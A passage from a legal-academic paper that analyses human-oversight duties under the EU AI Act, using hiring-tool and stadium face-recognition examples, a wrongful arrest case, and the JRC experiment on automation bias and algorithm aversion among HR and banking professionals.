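The paper is about AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little human involvement. Overseeing an agent might require the deployer to set up live monitoring and a way to undo the agent's actions, and a general duty to follow the manual may not extend that far. Spending three minutes on a CV is much less demanding. But the statement that deployers need not implement the measures covers all high-risk systems, including the retailer's tool.

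The text of the Act mostly supports reading the retailer's duty to follow the instructions as covering human oversight as well as how to operate the software. Article 13(3)(d) puts the oversight measures into the instructions, and Article 26(1) requires the retailer to use the tool in accordance with them. If the instructions call for a recruiter to review every application before rejection, and the retailer sends out rejections that nobody has reviewed, it is hard to argue that the retailer has followed the instructions. Article 26(1) also requires "organisational" measures, which would be an odd word if the duty covered only how to operate the software.

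Article 26(3) also implies that the retailer will implement the provider's oversight measures, though the retailer can choose how. In the European Commission's published text, the deployer's freedom to organise its resources is "for the purpose of implementing the human oversight measures indicated by the provider". Recital 91 similarly refers to people whom the deployer assigns to implement the instructions for use and human oversight.

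The fundamental rights impact assessment under Article 27 offers some indirect support. Public bodies have to carry it out, though ordinary private employers do not, as the law firm Taylor Wessing notes. A public employer must describe in the assessment how it implements the provider's oversight measures, which would be a strange requirement if it were free to ignore them.

Other scholars place the duty on the deployer, though in general terms. Laux and Ruschemeier describe the deployer as responsible for the organisational implementation of oversight. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026), which also deals with agents, proposes a method for planning oversight in advance and suggests that Article 26 could require deployers to use it.

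The opposite view has better arguments than the ones Gardhouse and colleagues give, including one from the history of the Act. The Commission dropped the leaked draft's express obligation to follow the provider's organisational measures, and a retailer could argue that a court should not bring it back through Article 26(1). However, the proposal kept the duty to follow the instructions, and the Commission may have dropped the separate obligation only because the two overlapped.

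Another argument is that Article 14(3)(b) mentions measures "appropriate to be implemented by the deployer", which is weaker than requiring the deployer to implement them. But Article 14 is addressed to providers, so we would expect the deployer's duty to appear elsewhere.

The argument from fairness is more persuasive. A breach of Article 26 can lead to a fine, and nobody should be fined for breaking a rule they could not have identified. This supports holding the retailer only to clear instructions, but it does little to excuse a retailer that ignored an instruction anyone could understand.

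Gardhouse and colleagues therefore go too far in saying that deployers do not have to implement the measures. If the instructions set out a definite measure that the retailer can carry out, the retailer most likely must carry it out. Their claim that the duty does not *clearly* cover complex mechanisms is more defensible, especially if the provider has left the deployer to work out what the mechanism should be. The Commission's planned guidelines on deployers' obligations could narrow the disagreement. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard expects national authorities to follow the Commission's guidelines on classification even though these are not binding, and guidelines on Article 26 would presumably carry similar weight.

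### Vague and unworkable instructions

Suppose the provider's only instruction on oversight is to "ensure appropriate human oversight of all rankings." An authority could hardly prove that the retailer had violated this. The provider is mainly at fault, because Article 14(3)(b) requires it to identify measures that the retailer can carry out and Article 13 requires it to write clear and complete instructions, and it has done neither. The retailer must still assign competent people to oversight under Article 26(2).

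Vague instructions also weaken the monitoring duty. As Gardhouse and colleagues observe, deployers must monitor "on the basis of the instructions for use", so how much they have to do depends on what the provider wrote. A provider that wants to please its customers therefore has a reason to ask little of them. Only the provider's own duties, and an authority willing to enforce them, counter this incentive.

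A provider can also ask for too much. For example, it might require that "a reviewer with statistical training must verify every score before use". The retailer has no such reviewers, and even a statistician couldn't verify a score without knowing how the tool calculated it. A provider that expects complaints may like this instruction because it can blame the retailer for not following it. But the measure is not "appropriate" under Article 14(3)(b), so the provider has also failed to comply.

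Punzi and colleagues offer providers a way to catch both problems before the sale. Working with the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, they converted Articles 9 to 15 and Annex IV into a checklist of 94 items with 488 questions about recruitment tools. Five of the questions deal with Article 14(3):

- Did the provider identify proportionate oversight measures before the sale?
- Did it build them into the design, for example as mandatory human intervention steps?
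- Are the measures it leaves to the deployer appropriate and feasible, and how did it establish this?
- Did it tell the deployer how to implement them?
- Can the provider and deployer keep exchanging feedback and refine the measures as new risks appear?

The third question is the most useful here because the provider has to answer it with a documented method, not just an assurance. The provider could, for example, time recruiters at a few customers as they try out the review. Punzi and colleagues suggest something similar for the part of the instructions that covers what to do when the tool becomes less accurate. They ask how much work this guidance would involve and whether the provider has checked with its deployer that it is actionable. Providers would do well to ask the same about every measure they leave to an employer.

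The checklist has no legal force, and Punzi and colleagues leave its empirical evaluation to future work. It may also be easier to use in their example than in this one. There, the provider is a bank and the deployer is a human resources department, and the two could presumably meet to discuss the workload. A company with hundreds of customers can consult only some of them, and a small shop's recruiters may have far less time than the recruiters it consulted.

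If the retailer discovers after the purchase that it can't follow an instruction, it should ask the provider in writing for an alternative and stop using the tool for the affected applications until it has one. Article 26(1) has no exception for difficult instructions. The word "appropriate" gives the retailer some flexibility in how it ensures compliance, but probably not enough to ignore a measure altogether. If the retailer keeps using the tool anyway, the provider can be at fault for choosing a bad measure, and the retailer for using the tool without the required oversight.

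### A hundred hours of review and a budget for twenty

Suppose the retailer receives 2,000 applications, and the instructions require a trained recruiter to spend at least three minutes on each one before a rejection goes out. Reviewing them all would take at least 100 hours, but the retailer pays for only 20. In that time, its recruiters can spend 36 seconds on each application, or spend the full three minutes on 400 of them and leave 1,600 unread.

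On these facts the retailer has breached Article 26(1), because it knew what the instructions required and did not provide for it. Article 26(3) lets the retailer choose how to staff the work, whether with one recruiter for two and a half weeks or five recruiters for half a week each, but the total is still 100 hours. The retailer has probably also failed to give its overseers the support Article 26(2) requires.

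The disagreement over Article 26(1) affects what an authority would have to show in this case. On the reading defended above, it only has to compare 20 hours with 100. If Gardhouse and colleagues are right, the three minutes do not bind the retailer, and the authority would have to show that 36 seconds per application is too little support for a competent recruiter. That is harder, since the retailer could reply that some CVs are obviously unsuitable.

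The provider would bear most of the fault if its instructions said only that recruiters should "review applications carefully", although its own tests showed that a proper review takes three minutes. It would have withheld the figure that the retailer needed to plan its staffing. The retailer would still bear some of the fault, because it should have realised that 36 seconds is very little time for careful review.

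Or suppose the instructions require review only of the 400 applications closest to the shortlist cut-off. That takes exactly 20 hours, so the retailer has followed the instructions. But if the tool misreads a common CV layout and ranks good applicants at the bottom, no recruiter will see them. The provider would have to explain why it considered this review sufficient. Adding a random sample of 100 low-ranked applications would take only five more hours and might reveal the problem.

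If the provider claims in its brochure that 20 hours are enough for 2,000 applications but requires 100 in its instructions, it has sold the tool for a use that its own safeguards do not fit, because sales material helps to define the intended purpose. The retailer has a good complaint against the provider, but Article 26(1) refers only to the instructions. The retailer should have asked about the contradiction before it started rejecting applicants.

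Through the kind of feedback that Punzi and colleagues ask about, the provider may also learn over time that most of its customers spend less than a minute per application. Once the provider knows that employers routinely skip the review, skipping it is a reasonably foreseeable misuse. Article 14(2) requires oversight to address the risks of such misuse, and repeating the instruction more prominently would hardly be enough to do that.

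It would be better to build in the forced review, so that the tool cannot send a rejection until a recruiter has opened the file and recorded a decision. With 20 hours of staff time and three minutes per application, 1,600 applications would remain pending. The retailer would notice the backlog and have to add staff, and applicants would get a late answer instead of a rejection that no one had considered. Recruiters under pressure might still click through each file in a few seconds. Experiments can test how well people catch a machine's mistakes even when they do look.

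Whoever is at fault, an authority or a rejected applicant will need evidence. Andrews, in *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, an article for a privacy professionals' association, notes that how closely people followed the instructions will matter if the technology causes harm. The retailer must keep the logs under its control for at least six months. An authority can work out the 36 seconds from these logs if they show when each recruiter opened and closed a file. If they show only the final decisions, the retailer can claim that its recruiters were thorough, and a rejected applicant will find it difficult to prove otherwise. The Act does not expressly require logs to record reading time, so whether they do depends largely on what the provider decided to build.

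The missing 80 hours also make it harder for the retailer to monitor the tool. If its recruiters spend their 20 hours on the 400 highest-ranked applications, they will have little chance of noticing that the tool puts applicants with CVs in a second language near the bottom. The retailer might then never have "reason to consider" that the tool presents a risk, and so never become obliged to suspend it.

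## Face recognition and the two-person check

Article 14(5) limits the provider's choice of oversight measures for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition by camera. In the European Commission's consolidated text, the measures must ensure that the deployer does not act on a match until at least two qualified people have separately confirmed it.

Suppose a football stadium has banned 300 fans for violence. Cameras at the gates compare arriving faces with photographs of the banned fans. When the software reports a match, two people must compare the faces and agree that they match before a steward may turn the person away. (The example assumes data protection law lets the stadium use such cameras, which is far from certain.) Recital 73 justifies the extra check on the ground that an incorrect match can have significant consequences for a person.

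The check applies only to systems that identify people from a database without their active involvement. According to the European Commission's *Recital 17*, this excludes systems whose sole purpose is to confirm that people are who they claim to be, so a gate that compares a fan's face with the photo on their season ticket does not need the two-person check. Article 14(5) covers both "real-time" systems, which identify people without significant delay, and "post-remote" systems, which can search last week's recordings. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, contains the definitions.

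### A design duty about the deployer's conduct

The rest of Article 14 is mainly about what a system allows people to do, but Article 14(5) requires a result: the deployer must not act before the two-person check is complete. However, Article 14 binds the provider, which has no staff at the gate when a steward stops a fan.

The paragraph probably requires measures strong enough to prevent action on an unconfirmed alert in normal use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. Read literally, it would put even a provider with a well-designed system in breach whenever a steward acted on such an alert. That can hardly be right, because the provider has to identify the measures before the sale, and an authority must be able to judge them then. Even on the less strict reading, "ensure" is more demanding than Article 14(4), which requires only that overseers be "enabled" to do certain things. A line in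 the manual telling stadiums to use two reviewers would not be enough if the provider could have designed the system to block action until both had confirmed the match.

Article 26 does not mention the two-person check, so the stadium's duty depends on the instructions for use. If they require two confirmations, the stadium must follow them under Article 26(1). (If Gardhouse and colleagues were right that deployers need not carry out the provider's measures, the stadium could skip the second reviewer without breaching the Act. Article 14(5) would then be rather pointless, which is another reason to doubt their reading.) If the instructions omit the check, the provider is at fault. It is unclear whether the stadium is too, because the phrase "no action or decision is taken by the deployer" sounds like a prohibition on the stadium but grammatically only describes what the provider's measures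 must achieve.

### What each side supplies

The provider can help most by designing the system so that no one can act on a match until two people have confirmed it. The stadium's system could send each match to two reviewers with separate log-ins, and withhold it from the stewards until both have confirmed it. The provider should also stop one account from confirming twice, and hide the first reviewer's answer until the second has decided.

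However, software can only block actions that pass through it, so it can't stop a reviewer sitting beside the gate from pointing at the fan.

The provider must also build in logging. Under Article 12(3), on the European Commission's *Article 12* page, the logs for these systems must record at least the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input data that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result under Article 14(5). The list does not expressly include what each reviewer decided or how long it took. A careful provider would log both, so that someone checking the logs could spot a reviewer who approves every match within a second.

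The stadium supplies the two people whenever the cameras are running. It has to train them and give them the authority to reject a match, even when the head of security is in a hurry. It also has to keep their judgements independent, for example by forbidding shared passwords.

Under Recital 73, the two-person check should not cause unnecessary burden or delay. The two people may come from different organisations, and one may be the person operating the system. It can be enough for the system to record their separate verifications automatically. A small stadium could therefore rely on its own camera operator and a remote reviewer at a security company that serves several clubs.

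The Act does not define "separately". Two people who discuss a match in front of one screen have hardly verified it separately. The case is harder to classify when the second reviewer works alone but knows that the first has already confirmed the match. The wording permits this, but the second opinion is then worth less.

### The exception for police, borders and asylum

The two-person requirement does not apply to systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. Without such a law, the police need two people too, and a force that is short of staff cannot exempt itself. It is less clear how explicit the law must be. If a statute lets one trained officer confirm matches and does not mention proportionality, the government would probably argue that the statute implicitly treats the two-person requirement as disproportionate.

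A statute that creates a new search power is a natural place to set the number of reviewers, and German draft laws of June 2025 would create such a power. They would let authorities compare photographs with pictures publicly available on the internet to find not only suspects but also contacts, victims and witnesses, and to establish the identity or nationality of asylum seekers. The research service of the German Bundestag, which examined the drafts, notes that an authority can be the provider or the deployer, depending on whether it develops the system itself or buys it.

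Where the exception applies, the provider must still design the system for effective oversight, and the deployer must still assign that oversight to competent people with authority and support. But the provider no longer has to ensure that a second person confirms the identification, so more depends on whom the deployer chooses as its only reviewer.

Article 12(3) has no matching exception, so the provider must apparently still build the function that records who verified a result, even for a police force that has no two-person check. A company that sells to both stadiums and police will probably offer a setting that turns off the second confirmation, and should then make sure that only exempt customers can use it.

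Article 26(10) adds some protection when police search recorded images. Law enforcement authorities may not take a decision with an adverse legal effect based solely on the system's output. To search for a particular suspect or convicted person, they also need authorisation from a court or a suitable administrative authority, within 48 hours at the latest. They do not need it for the initial identification of a potential suspect based on objective and verifiable facts linked to the offence, which seems to cover the common case of a burglar on CCTV.

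The ban on decisions based "solely" on the output is a weak substitute for a second reviewer. If one officer glances at a match and agrees, the police can argue that the decision also rested on the officer's judgement. Article 26(10) does not impose even this restriction on an asylum office that is not a law enforcement authority.

The Act largely bans law enforcement from using live face recognition and other real-time remote identification in publicly accessible spaces, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains. The exception to the two-person check therefore matters most for searches of recorded images, and for borders and asylum.

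### How well people compare faces

Most people recognise their friends easily but are bad at matching strangers' faces. In a typical test, an observer sees two faces and decides whether they belong to the same person. *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* reports that the average observer gets 10–30% of these judgements wrong, depending on the test. Some people are nearly perfect, and others barely do better than chance. *Differences between and within individuals, and subprocesses of face cognition* reports error rates of 10–20% even in tasks designed to maximise accuracy.

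*Testing the effects of presentation modality and presence of similarity percentages*, a study of Italy's automatic image recognition system, cites an earlier experiment with much worse results, in which participants had error rates of over 50% with unfamiliar adult faces and over 60% with children's.

Because people differ so much in their ability at this task, the stadium should test its reviewers before appointing them. Someone can complete a training course and still perform near chance.

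We cannot work out how much a second reviewer adds from one person's error rate alone. Suppose each reviewer wrongly confirms 20 out of 100 false matches. If their errors are independent, both will confirm only 4 of the 100. If the second reviewer always follows the first, both will confirm the same 20, and the second check will catch no errors. The true figure should usually lie in between, because the software picks out faces that look alike, and a pair that fools one person is likely to fool another.

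The check also causes more true matches to be rejected. If each reviewer wrongly rejects 20 out of 100 true matches, and their errors are again independent, both will confirm only 64. The stadium would turn away fewer innocent fans but let in more banned ones. Article 14(5) requires the check despite this trade-off, but a state that invokes the exception may not want to accept it.

Reviewers see what the software suggests, which makes it hard for them to judge independently. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches but can bias users* describes both the benefit and the risk of this help, and *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* also deals with how an algorithm's answer biases human decisions. A colleague's answer could plausibly sway a reviewer too, which is a good reason for the provider to hide it. Reviewers at the stadium also have little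 time, because a fan reaches the gate within seconds of the alert, and *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* indicates that people rely more on automation when rushed.

A very accurate system can make reviewers complacent too. London's Metropolitan Police received 2,077 live alerts in 2024–25, of which 2,067 were true, according to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office. A reviewer who confirmed every alert without looking would have been right 99.5% of the time. Searches of recorded images, by contrast, return a list of the most similar faces, most or all of which will belong to the wrong people.

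### A wrongful arrest after officers confirmed the match

On 8 January 2026, British police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a 26-year-old software engineer, at home in Southampton. They suspected him of a £3,000 burglary in Milton Keynes, 100 miles away, and held him for nearly ten hours. Wilding and Booth report in *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary* that software had matched CCTV footage of the burglar with a photograph of Choudhury in the national police database. The database held his photograph only because police had wrongly arrested him in 2021. The case shows how human confirmation can fail, but it does not show how a court would apply Article 14(5), because the AI Act does not bind British police.

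Thames Valley Police, which had requested the arrest, apologised for the distress but denied that the arrest was unlawful. The force said it had relied on the investigating officers' "own visual assessment" that Choudhury matched the man in the footage. It did not say how many officers had compared the images or whether they had done so separately. It also told Choudhury that the arrest may have resulted from bias in the software. In tests commissioned by the Home Office, the British interior ministry, the software's false positive rate at certain settings was 4.0% for Asian faces and 0.04% for white ones.

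On paper, the police already had a two-person check. In the procedure described by the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of those tests, a trained operator compares the faces and, after confirming a match, passes the image to an investigating officer for review. The officer therefore knows that the operator has confirmed the match. Officers must also look for other evidence before they act on a match.

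In *How My Client Alvi Choudhury Was Wrongfully Arrested*, Choudhury's solicitor, Gould (2026), lists warning signs that he believes the officers ignored: the distance, the lack of any convictions and a database photograph more than four years old. Choudhury says the burglar looked about ten years younger than him and had no beard. By his account, the officers who came to interview him said they knew from the footage and his picture that he was not the suspect.

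The missing measures were mainly for the deployer to carry out: an independent second look and a search for other evidence before the arrest. Officers could have asked where Choudhury was on the day of the burglary, and he could have pointed to his work meetings in Southampton. A block in the software would probably not have helped if both reviewers had clicked "confirm", and the arrest took place outside the software. A provider could still make such mistakes less likely by prominently displaying the age of each photograph. *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* points out that face recognition can be quite inaccurate when the images were taken several years apart.

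UK police inspectors found similar problems in November 2026. Some investigators did not know that a match is intelligence, not evidence, and some acted on matches without making enough further enquiries, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), a second-hand account of the inspectors' report. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by a company that sells face recognition software, adds that the police did not always record their searches. UK police made 291,341 such searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match. Without a record, nobody can establish later who confirmed a match or why. Article 12(3)(d) partly closes this gap.

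Choudhury is seeking damages from Thames Valley Police for false imprisonment and for breaches of data protection, privacy and equality law, according to Doughty Street Chambers' *Automated facial recognition software*. He is suing the force that used the software, not Cognitec, the German company that supplied the algorithm.

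## An experiment on overseers and the causes of automation bias

The two-person check relies on people judging for themselves after seeing a machine's answer. In 2023, the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's in-house science service, tested how well this works in hiring and lending. It recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany and gave some of them advice from a discriminatory AI system. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues published the main findings in a conference paper, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, and the full results in a 2025 report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*.

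### How the experiment worked

To have real applicants, the researchers first recruited 528 members of the public, who had five minutes to add up as many sets of four numbers as they could. They also played a trust game, in which a loan of 100 points would grow to 300 and they decided how much to pay back. The sums represented job performance, and the repayment represented reliability as a borrower.

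The researchers used these results to train two kinds of AI system that predicted how well an applicant would do. The "generic" AI used age, education, income, an interview score, gender and nationality. It gave much better grades to men and somewhat better grades to Germans. The "fair" AI left out gender and nationality.

Each professional then made 12 choices, each between two applicants, and earned more if the chosen applicants did well. Of the professionals, 460 had no AI, 474 had the fair AI and 477 had the generic AI. Beforehand, they all stated which characteristics mattered to them and which type of applicant they preferred, so the researchers could compare these preferences with the actual choices.

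Professionals who had an AI saw a grade for each applicant overall and for each of the applicant's characteristics. With the generic AI, the screen could show two plus signs beside "male" and two minus signs beside "female". The researchers also told this group that the AI took gender and nationality into account and that relying on it could therefore lead them to discriminate, and included a comprehension question about this. Everyone was free to disregard the grades. The reviewers with the generic AI therefore had much of what Article 14(4) requires: an explanation of the output, information about the system's main weakness and the power to reject its advice.

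### What the professionals did

The overseers mostly ignored the AI. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two levels higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They followed the fair AI no more often than the generic one.

Even this weak influence affected who was chosen. Without AI, the professionals slightly preferred women. In the full report's regression, a woman had roughly a 54% chance of being chosen over an otherwise similar man. This preference disappeared with the fair AI. According to the conference paper, it turned into discrimination against women with the generic AI. The full report's summary agrees, but its detailed analysis finds that, across all the professionals, both AIs reduced the disadvantage for men and the generic AI's gender grades had only a marginal effect. Among male professionals, however, it finds that the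 generic AI turned a bias against men into one against women. The result for nationality is firmer, since both publications find that the generic AI made the professionals less likely to choose Italians.

German professionals still tended to choose Germans when they used the fair AI, which ignored nationality. In all three groups, professionals who had stated a stronger preference for women or Italians chose them more often.

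The researchers had also considered whether a fair AI could make a prejudiced reviewer's discrimination more precise. Suppose a woman would produce work worth 7 and a man work worth 6, and the reviewer hires a woman only if she is at least 2 points better. With accurate scores from an AI, the reviewer picks the man. Without them, the reviewer might misjudge the two as 8 and 5 and pick the woman. The experiment showed no sign of this effect, as stated preferences influenced choices about equally with and without AI.

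By ignoring the advice, the professionals also chose worse applicants than the AI recommended:

| Average result | No AI | Fair AI | Generic AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points repaid by the borrowers they chose | 109 | 107 | 110 |
| Points repaid by the borrowers the AI recommended | – | 115 | 120 |
| Correct sums by the workers they chose | 59 | 60 | 60 |
| Correct sums by the workers the AI recommended | – | 61 | 65 |

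The generic AI's recommendations were the most profitable, so a reviewer who cared only about earnings had a reason to follow them even though they were discriminatory. A bank that pays bonuses for repaid loans could create the same incentive. However, the table probably overstates how well both AIs performed, because the researchers did not test them on a separate group of applicants.

### What this means for relying on a reviewer

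The EU Policy Lab, the JRC unit behind the study, stated that overseers largely ignored the AI's advice (EU Policy Lab, 2024). It later stressed that they were just as likely to follow an AI whether or not its developers had programmed it to be fair (EU Policy Lab, 2025). These findings are consistent because the professionals resisted the AI in general, but did not resist the discriminatory AI more than the fair one.

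Gaudeul and colleagues therefore diagnose algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. Algorithm aversion is a tendency to reject a machine's advice even when following it would give better results. Article 14 mentions only automation bias, but a reviewer who rejects advice more or less indiscriminately also fails to correct a biased system, and may replace a fair recommendation with one based on personal prejudice.

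This makes override rates hard to interpret. The professionals in the experiment rejected even the AI's strongest recommendations about 45% of the time, and the generic AI still put Italians at a disadvantage. If recruiters at the retailer in the hiring example departed from the tool's ranking equally often, that would not prove to an authority that they think for themselves. The retailer would have to examine which applicants gained and lost from the overrides.

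Asking the recruiters how much they rely on the AI would not help much, because in the experiment, people's answers to that question had no significant relationship with how often they followed it. Participants also rated the two AIs as equally fair, even though the researchers had told them which kind they were using.

The researchers later interviewed 13 of the professionals, who saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. If their company told them to favour certain people, they would do so even if they noticed the bias. They asked for clearer guidance on when to override an AI, and for feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well. The provider could put such guidance in the instructions, but only the deployer can change what it expects of its staff.

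The experiment has several limits. Adding numbers for five minutes is a poor substitute for a job, and the professionals earned only about €4 to €6 from their choices. The paired applicants had fairly close overall grades, so reviewers might respond differently to a more obvious mistake. About a third of the people who entered the survey failed the comprehension questions and dropped out of the sample, which may have left more attentive reviewers than an ordinary office has. Nobody had to justify a decision to a manager, as a real recruiter might.

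Another limit is the reviewers' role in the experiment. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish a "gate", a person without whom there is no decision, from a "switch", a person who can interrupt a process that otherwise runs by itself. They regard oversight under Article 14 as the role of a switch, whereas the Spanish agency recommends approval of each output as a form of oversight. The professionals in the experiment were gates, because nobody got a job or a loan until a professional chose them. The results therefore apply more directly to a recruiter who picks from a ranked list than to someone monitoring a tool that sends out rejections automatically.

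Often one person has both roles. A recruiter may use the ranking to choose applicants and also be responsible for noticing when it goes wrong. Baum and Laux treat this as a design problem. Someone who has formed an opinion with the help of a ranking is in a bad position to check that ranking independently.

### Comparing design measures with organisational ones

The JRC experiment cannot show whether a provider's design measures work better than a deployer's organisational ones, because it did not vary the explanations, the workload or the reviewers' training. It does give a reason to doubt that explanations are enough on their own, because people followed the generic AI as often as they followed the fair AI, even though the generic AI's grades openly showed the effect of gender.

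An article in The Parliament Magazine reports a similar result from another experiment, in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations even after being told how the algorithm worked. The article's examples of successful oversight include child welfare experts in the UK who corrected an algorithm's wrong advice and millions of chatbot users who have spotted factual errors. The results may differ because a person who knows the subject can recognise a single false statement, whereas bias in a ranking becomes visible only across many applicants.

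Sterz and colleagues cite research on two other measures, confidence scores and training for overseers, which can help people oversee AI but do so inconsistently. A provider can build confidence scores into the system, while training is mainly up to the deployer. Workload probably matters too, since the face-matching experiment on time pressure found that people rely more on automation when rushed. Time pressure could also weaken design measures, because a confidence score is of little use to a recruiter who has no time to look into the doubtful cases.

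Laux and Ruschemeier describe further measures that reformers have proposed against racial and gender bias in American courts. These include on-screen reminders that the decision-maker is fallible, a slower pace, simpler tasks and records that could reveal a pattern of biased decisions. A provider could build in the reminders and the records, but a slower pace also takes up more of the deployer's staff time. The measures may not transfer well to automation bias, which psychologists see mainly as a problem of attention, not prejudice. But the reviewers' own preferences also influenced their choices in the JRC experiment, so an employer may have to deal with both problems.

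None of this evidence shows that either type of measure works better than the other. To compare them fairly, an experiment would have to give all reviewers the same task while changing, for example, the interface for some and the workload for others. Until there are better results, providers have little basis for claiming that an explanation makes up for rushed reviewers, or deployers for claiming that a training course makes up for a confusing interface.

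### Who has to deal with automation bias

Laux and Ruschemeier use the psychological research to criticise how the Act divides responsibility. The table sorts the main causes they list by who can influence them.

| Possible cause of automation bias | Who can influence it |
|---|---|
| Design of the interface | Provider |
| Information about the system and its output | Mainly the provider |
| Complexity of the task | Both |
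| Training | Mainly the deployer |
| Workload and tiredness | Deployer |
| Accountability for the outcome | Deployer |
| Colleagues and the working environment | Deployer |
| Personality traits, such as conscientiousness | Deployer, to some extent, when it chooses overseers |

Article 14(4)(b) addresses little of this, because it only requires the provider to enable overseers to be aware of the bias and does not expressly require anyone to reduce it. Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will treat this requirement as a duty to notify. For example, the provider of a hiring tool could put a sentence about automation bias on the login page and consider its duty met.

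They argue that this would not be enough, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, and a warning that changes nothing does not make it effective. This is a good reading of Article 14 as a whole. The JRC experiment gives it some support, because a specific warning about discrimination did not make people follow the generic AI less than the fair one. But everyone in the generic group received the warning, so we do not know whether they would have followed the AI more without it.

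Measures against automation bias can also go too far. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that they can make people distrust good advice, and that Article 14(4)(b) gives providers an incentive to err in that direction. The resulting mistakes would harm the deployer and could lead to applicants losing a job or a loan. In the JRC experiment, for example, the professionals already trusted the AI too little, so telling them to be more sceptical of the fair AI might have left more room for their own preferences.

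Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that Article 14's focus on automation bias may reflect a choice to tolerate human error as long as machines do not take over the decision. That may explain the wording, but the article need not mean that rejecting an output is always safe. It also requires overseers to be able to understand the system's capacities and interpret its output correctly, and an overseer who can do both should know when the system is reliable.

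### Whether Article 26(2) fills the gap

Article 26(2) does not mention automation bias, but Laux and Ruschemeier argue that Article 14, which does, should help determine what competence, training and support are "necessary" for overseers. They reason that if the legislators considered the bias important enough to name, deployers should also have to make overseers aware of it, as far as deployers control its causes. They call this interpretation possible and plausible.

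A person who does not know that people tend to over-rely on rankings can hardly have the necessary training to oversee one. A deployer could object that the legislators put automation bias in the provider's article and left it out of the deployer's, but the omission means little because Article 26(2) does not list any specific skills.

Workload is a harder case because giving a recruiter fewer files may reduce automation bias without making the recruiter any more aware of it. Laux and Ruschemeier criticise the Act for limiting itself to awareness when other measures could reduce the bias. However, the "support" required by Article 26(2) is not tied to awareness and should include enough time for the task. Accountability and office culture are harder to fit under "support". Recruiters with all the competence, training and formal authority they need may still defer to the tool if their manager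 praises them for speed and never asks about their overrides.

Article 26(2) therefore fills much of the gap, but it sets no maximum workload, so an authority would have to show that a particular workload left reviewers without the necessary support. The provider can make the duty more specific by identifying organisational measures under Article 14(3)(b). If the provider finds in testing that reviewers miss more errors after two hours, it can put a two-hour limit in the instructions, which the deployer then most likely has to follow under Article 26(1). This works only if the provider has run the tests and is willing to tell its customers that the tool requires more staff.

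Proving a breach would be difficult in any case. Awareness is a state of mind, and as Laux and Ruschemeier note, it is rarely possible to tell from a single decision that automation bias influenced it. They consider expert testimony the most practical evidence. A psychologist could examine the working conditions, the information that overseers received and the time stamps of their decisions. If a recruiter approved 50 rankings in 50 seconds, the psychologist could give useful evidence without knowing what the recruiter was thinking.

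The right decision may also be unclear. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a hiring tool whose provider considers the results fair if each group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's rate. Ten men and ten women apply, and four men and three women get interviews. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the tool fails the provider's test. But inviting one more woman would have made the rates equal, so the overseer might reasonably consider the selection fair. EU discrimination law does not simply adopt the provider's threshold, and a court could disagree with both the provider and the overseer. Without an agreed right answer, it is hard to establish that the overseer relied on the tool too much.

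### Testing oversight before the system reaches its users

The provider must design for effective oversight before the sale, when it may not know who the overseers will be or how much time they will have. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares checklists and empirical tests as ways to check whether oversight meets the legal requirements.

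A checklist turns Article 14 into items that an auditor can tick off. Langer and colleagues give examples, such as whether the overseer knows about the tendency to over-trust AI, has had adequate training and has a stop button. Checklists are cheap and familiar from other product rules, but an organisation can pass one without effective oversight. The generic AI group in the JRC experiment would have passed several plausible items, because its members knew that the AI could lead them to discriminate, saw how it had graded each characteristic and could reject any recommendation.

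In an empirical test, people oversee the system for a set period while researchers measure whether they notice bad outputs, intervene when necessary and override the decisions they should. Researchers can also compare several designs, such as different kinds of explanation. Langer and colleagues see such tests as the way to find out whether oversight works, but warn that they require a lot of money and expertise. The results may not apply elsewhere, and reliable conclusions often require several studies.

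How much work a test takes depends on what it is looking for. If a reviewer makes 100 choices between equally good applicants and the AI has no influence, the reviewer will still choose the applicant the AI recommends at least 55 times in about 18% of such tests, by chance. A result of 55% becomes reasonably strong evidence of influence only after roughly 400 choices. The JRC collected almost 17,000, far more than a small employer could. Testing whether reviewers notice definite errors is much easier. A provider could plant 20 misread CVs among 200 and count how many the reviewers catch.

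Langer and colleagues suggest combining the methods by running an empirical test where a checklist does not give a clear result. They mention that internal or external auditors could use the checklists, and that specialists in psychology or human-computer interaction could run the empirical tests. In practice, who could run each test depends largely on who has access to the system and its overseers.

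| Who | Checklist | Empirical test |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Checks the interface, controls and instructions before the sale | Tries out the system with stand-in reviewers or a few pilot customers |
| Deployer | Checks training, authority and staffing before use | Plants errors in a test environment and counts how many its own staff catch |
| Outside auditor | Checks the records of both organisations | Repeats a test or commissions a new one when the records leave doubts |
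| Public research body | Helps to decide which items are worth including | Runs large studies that single companies cannot afford |

The provider's test is the only empirical one that can take place before the system reaches its deployers. But stand-in reviewers know they are being tested and have no other work to do, so they will probably catch more errors than a tired recruiter would. The provider should therefore test under the worst conditions it can reasonably expect and state those conditions in the instructions. If reviewers caught 18 of the 20 planted errors with three minutes per file but only 9 with one minute, the deployer needs to know both figures.

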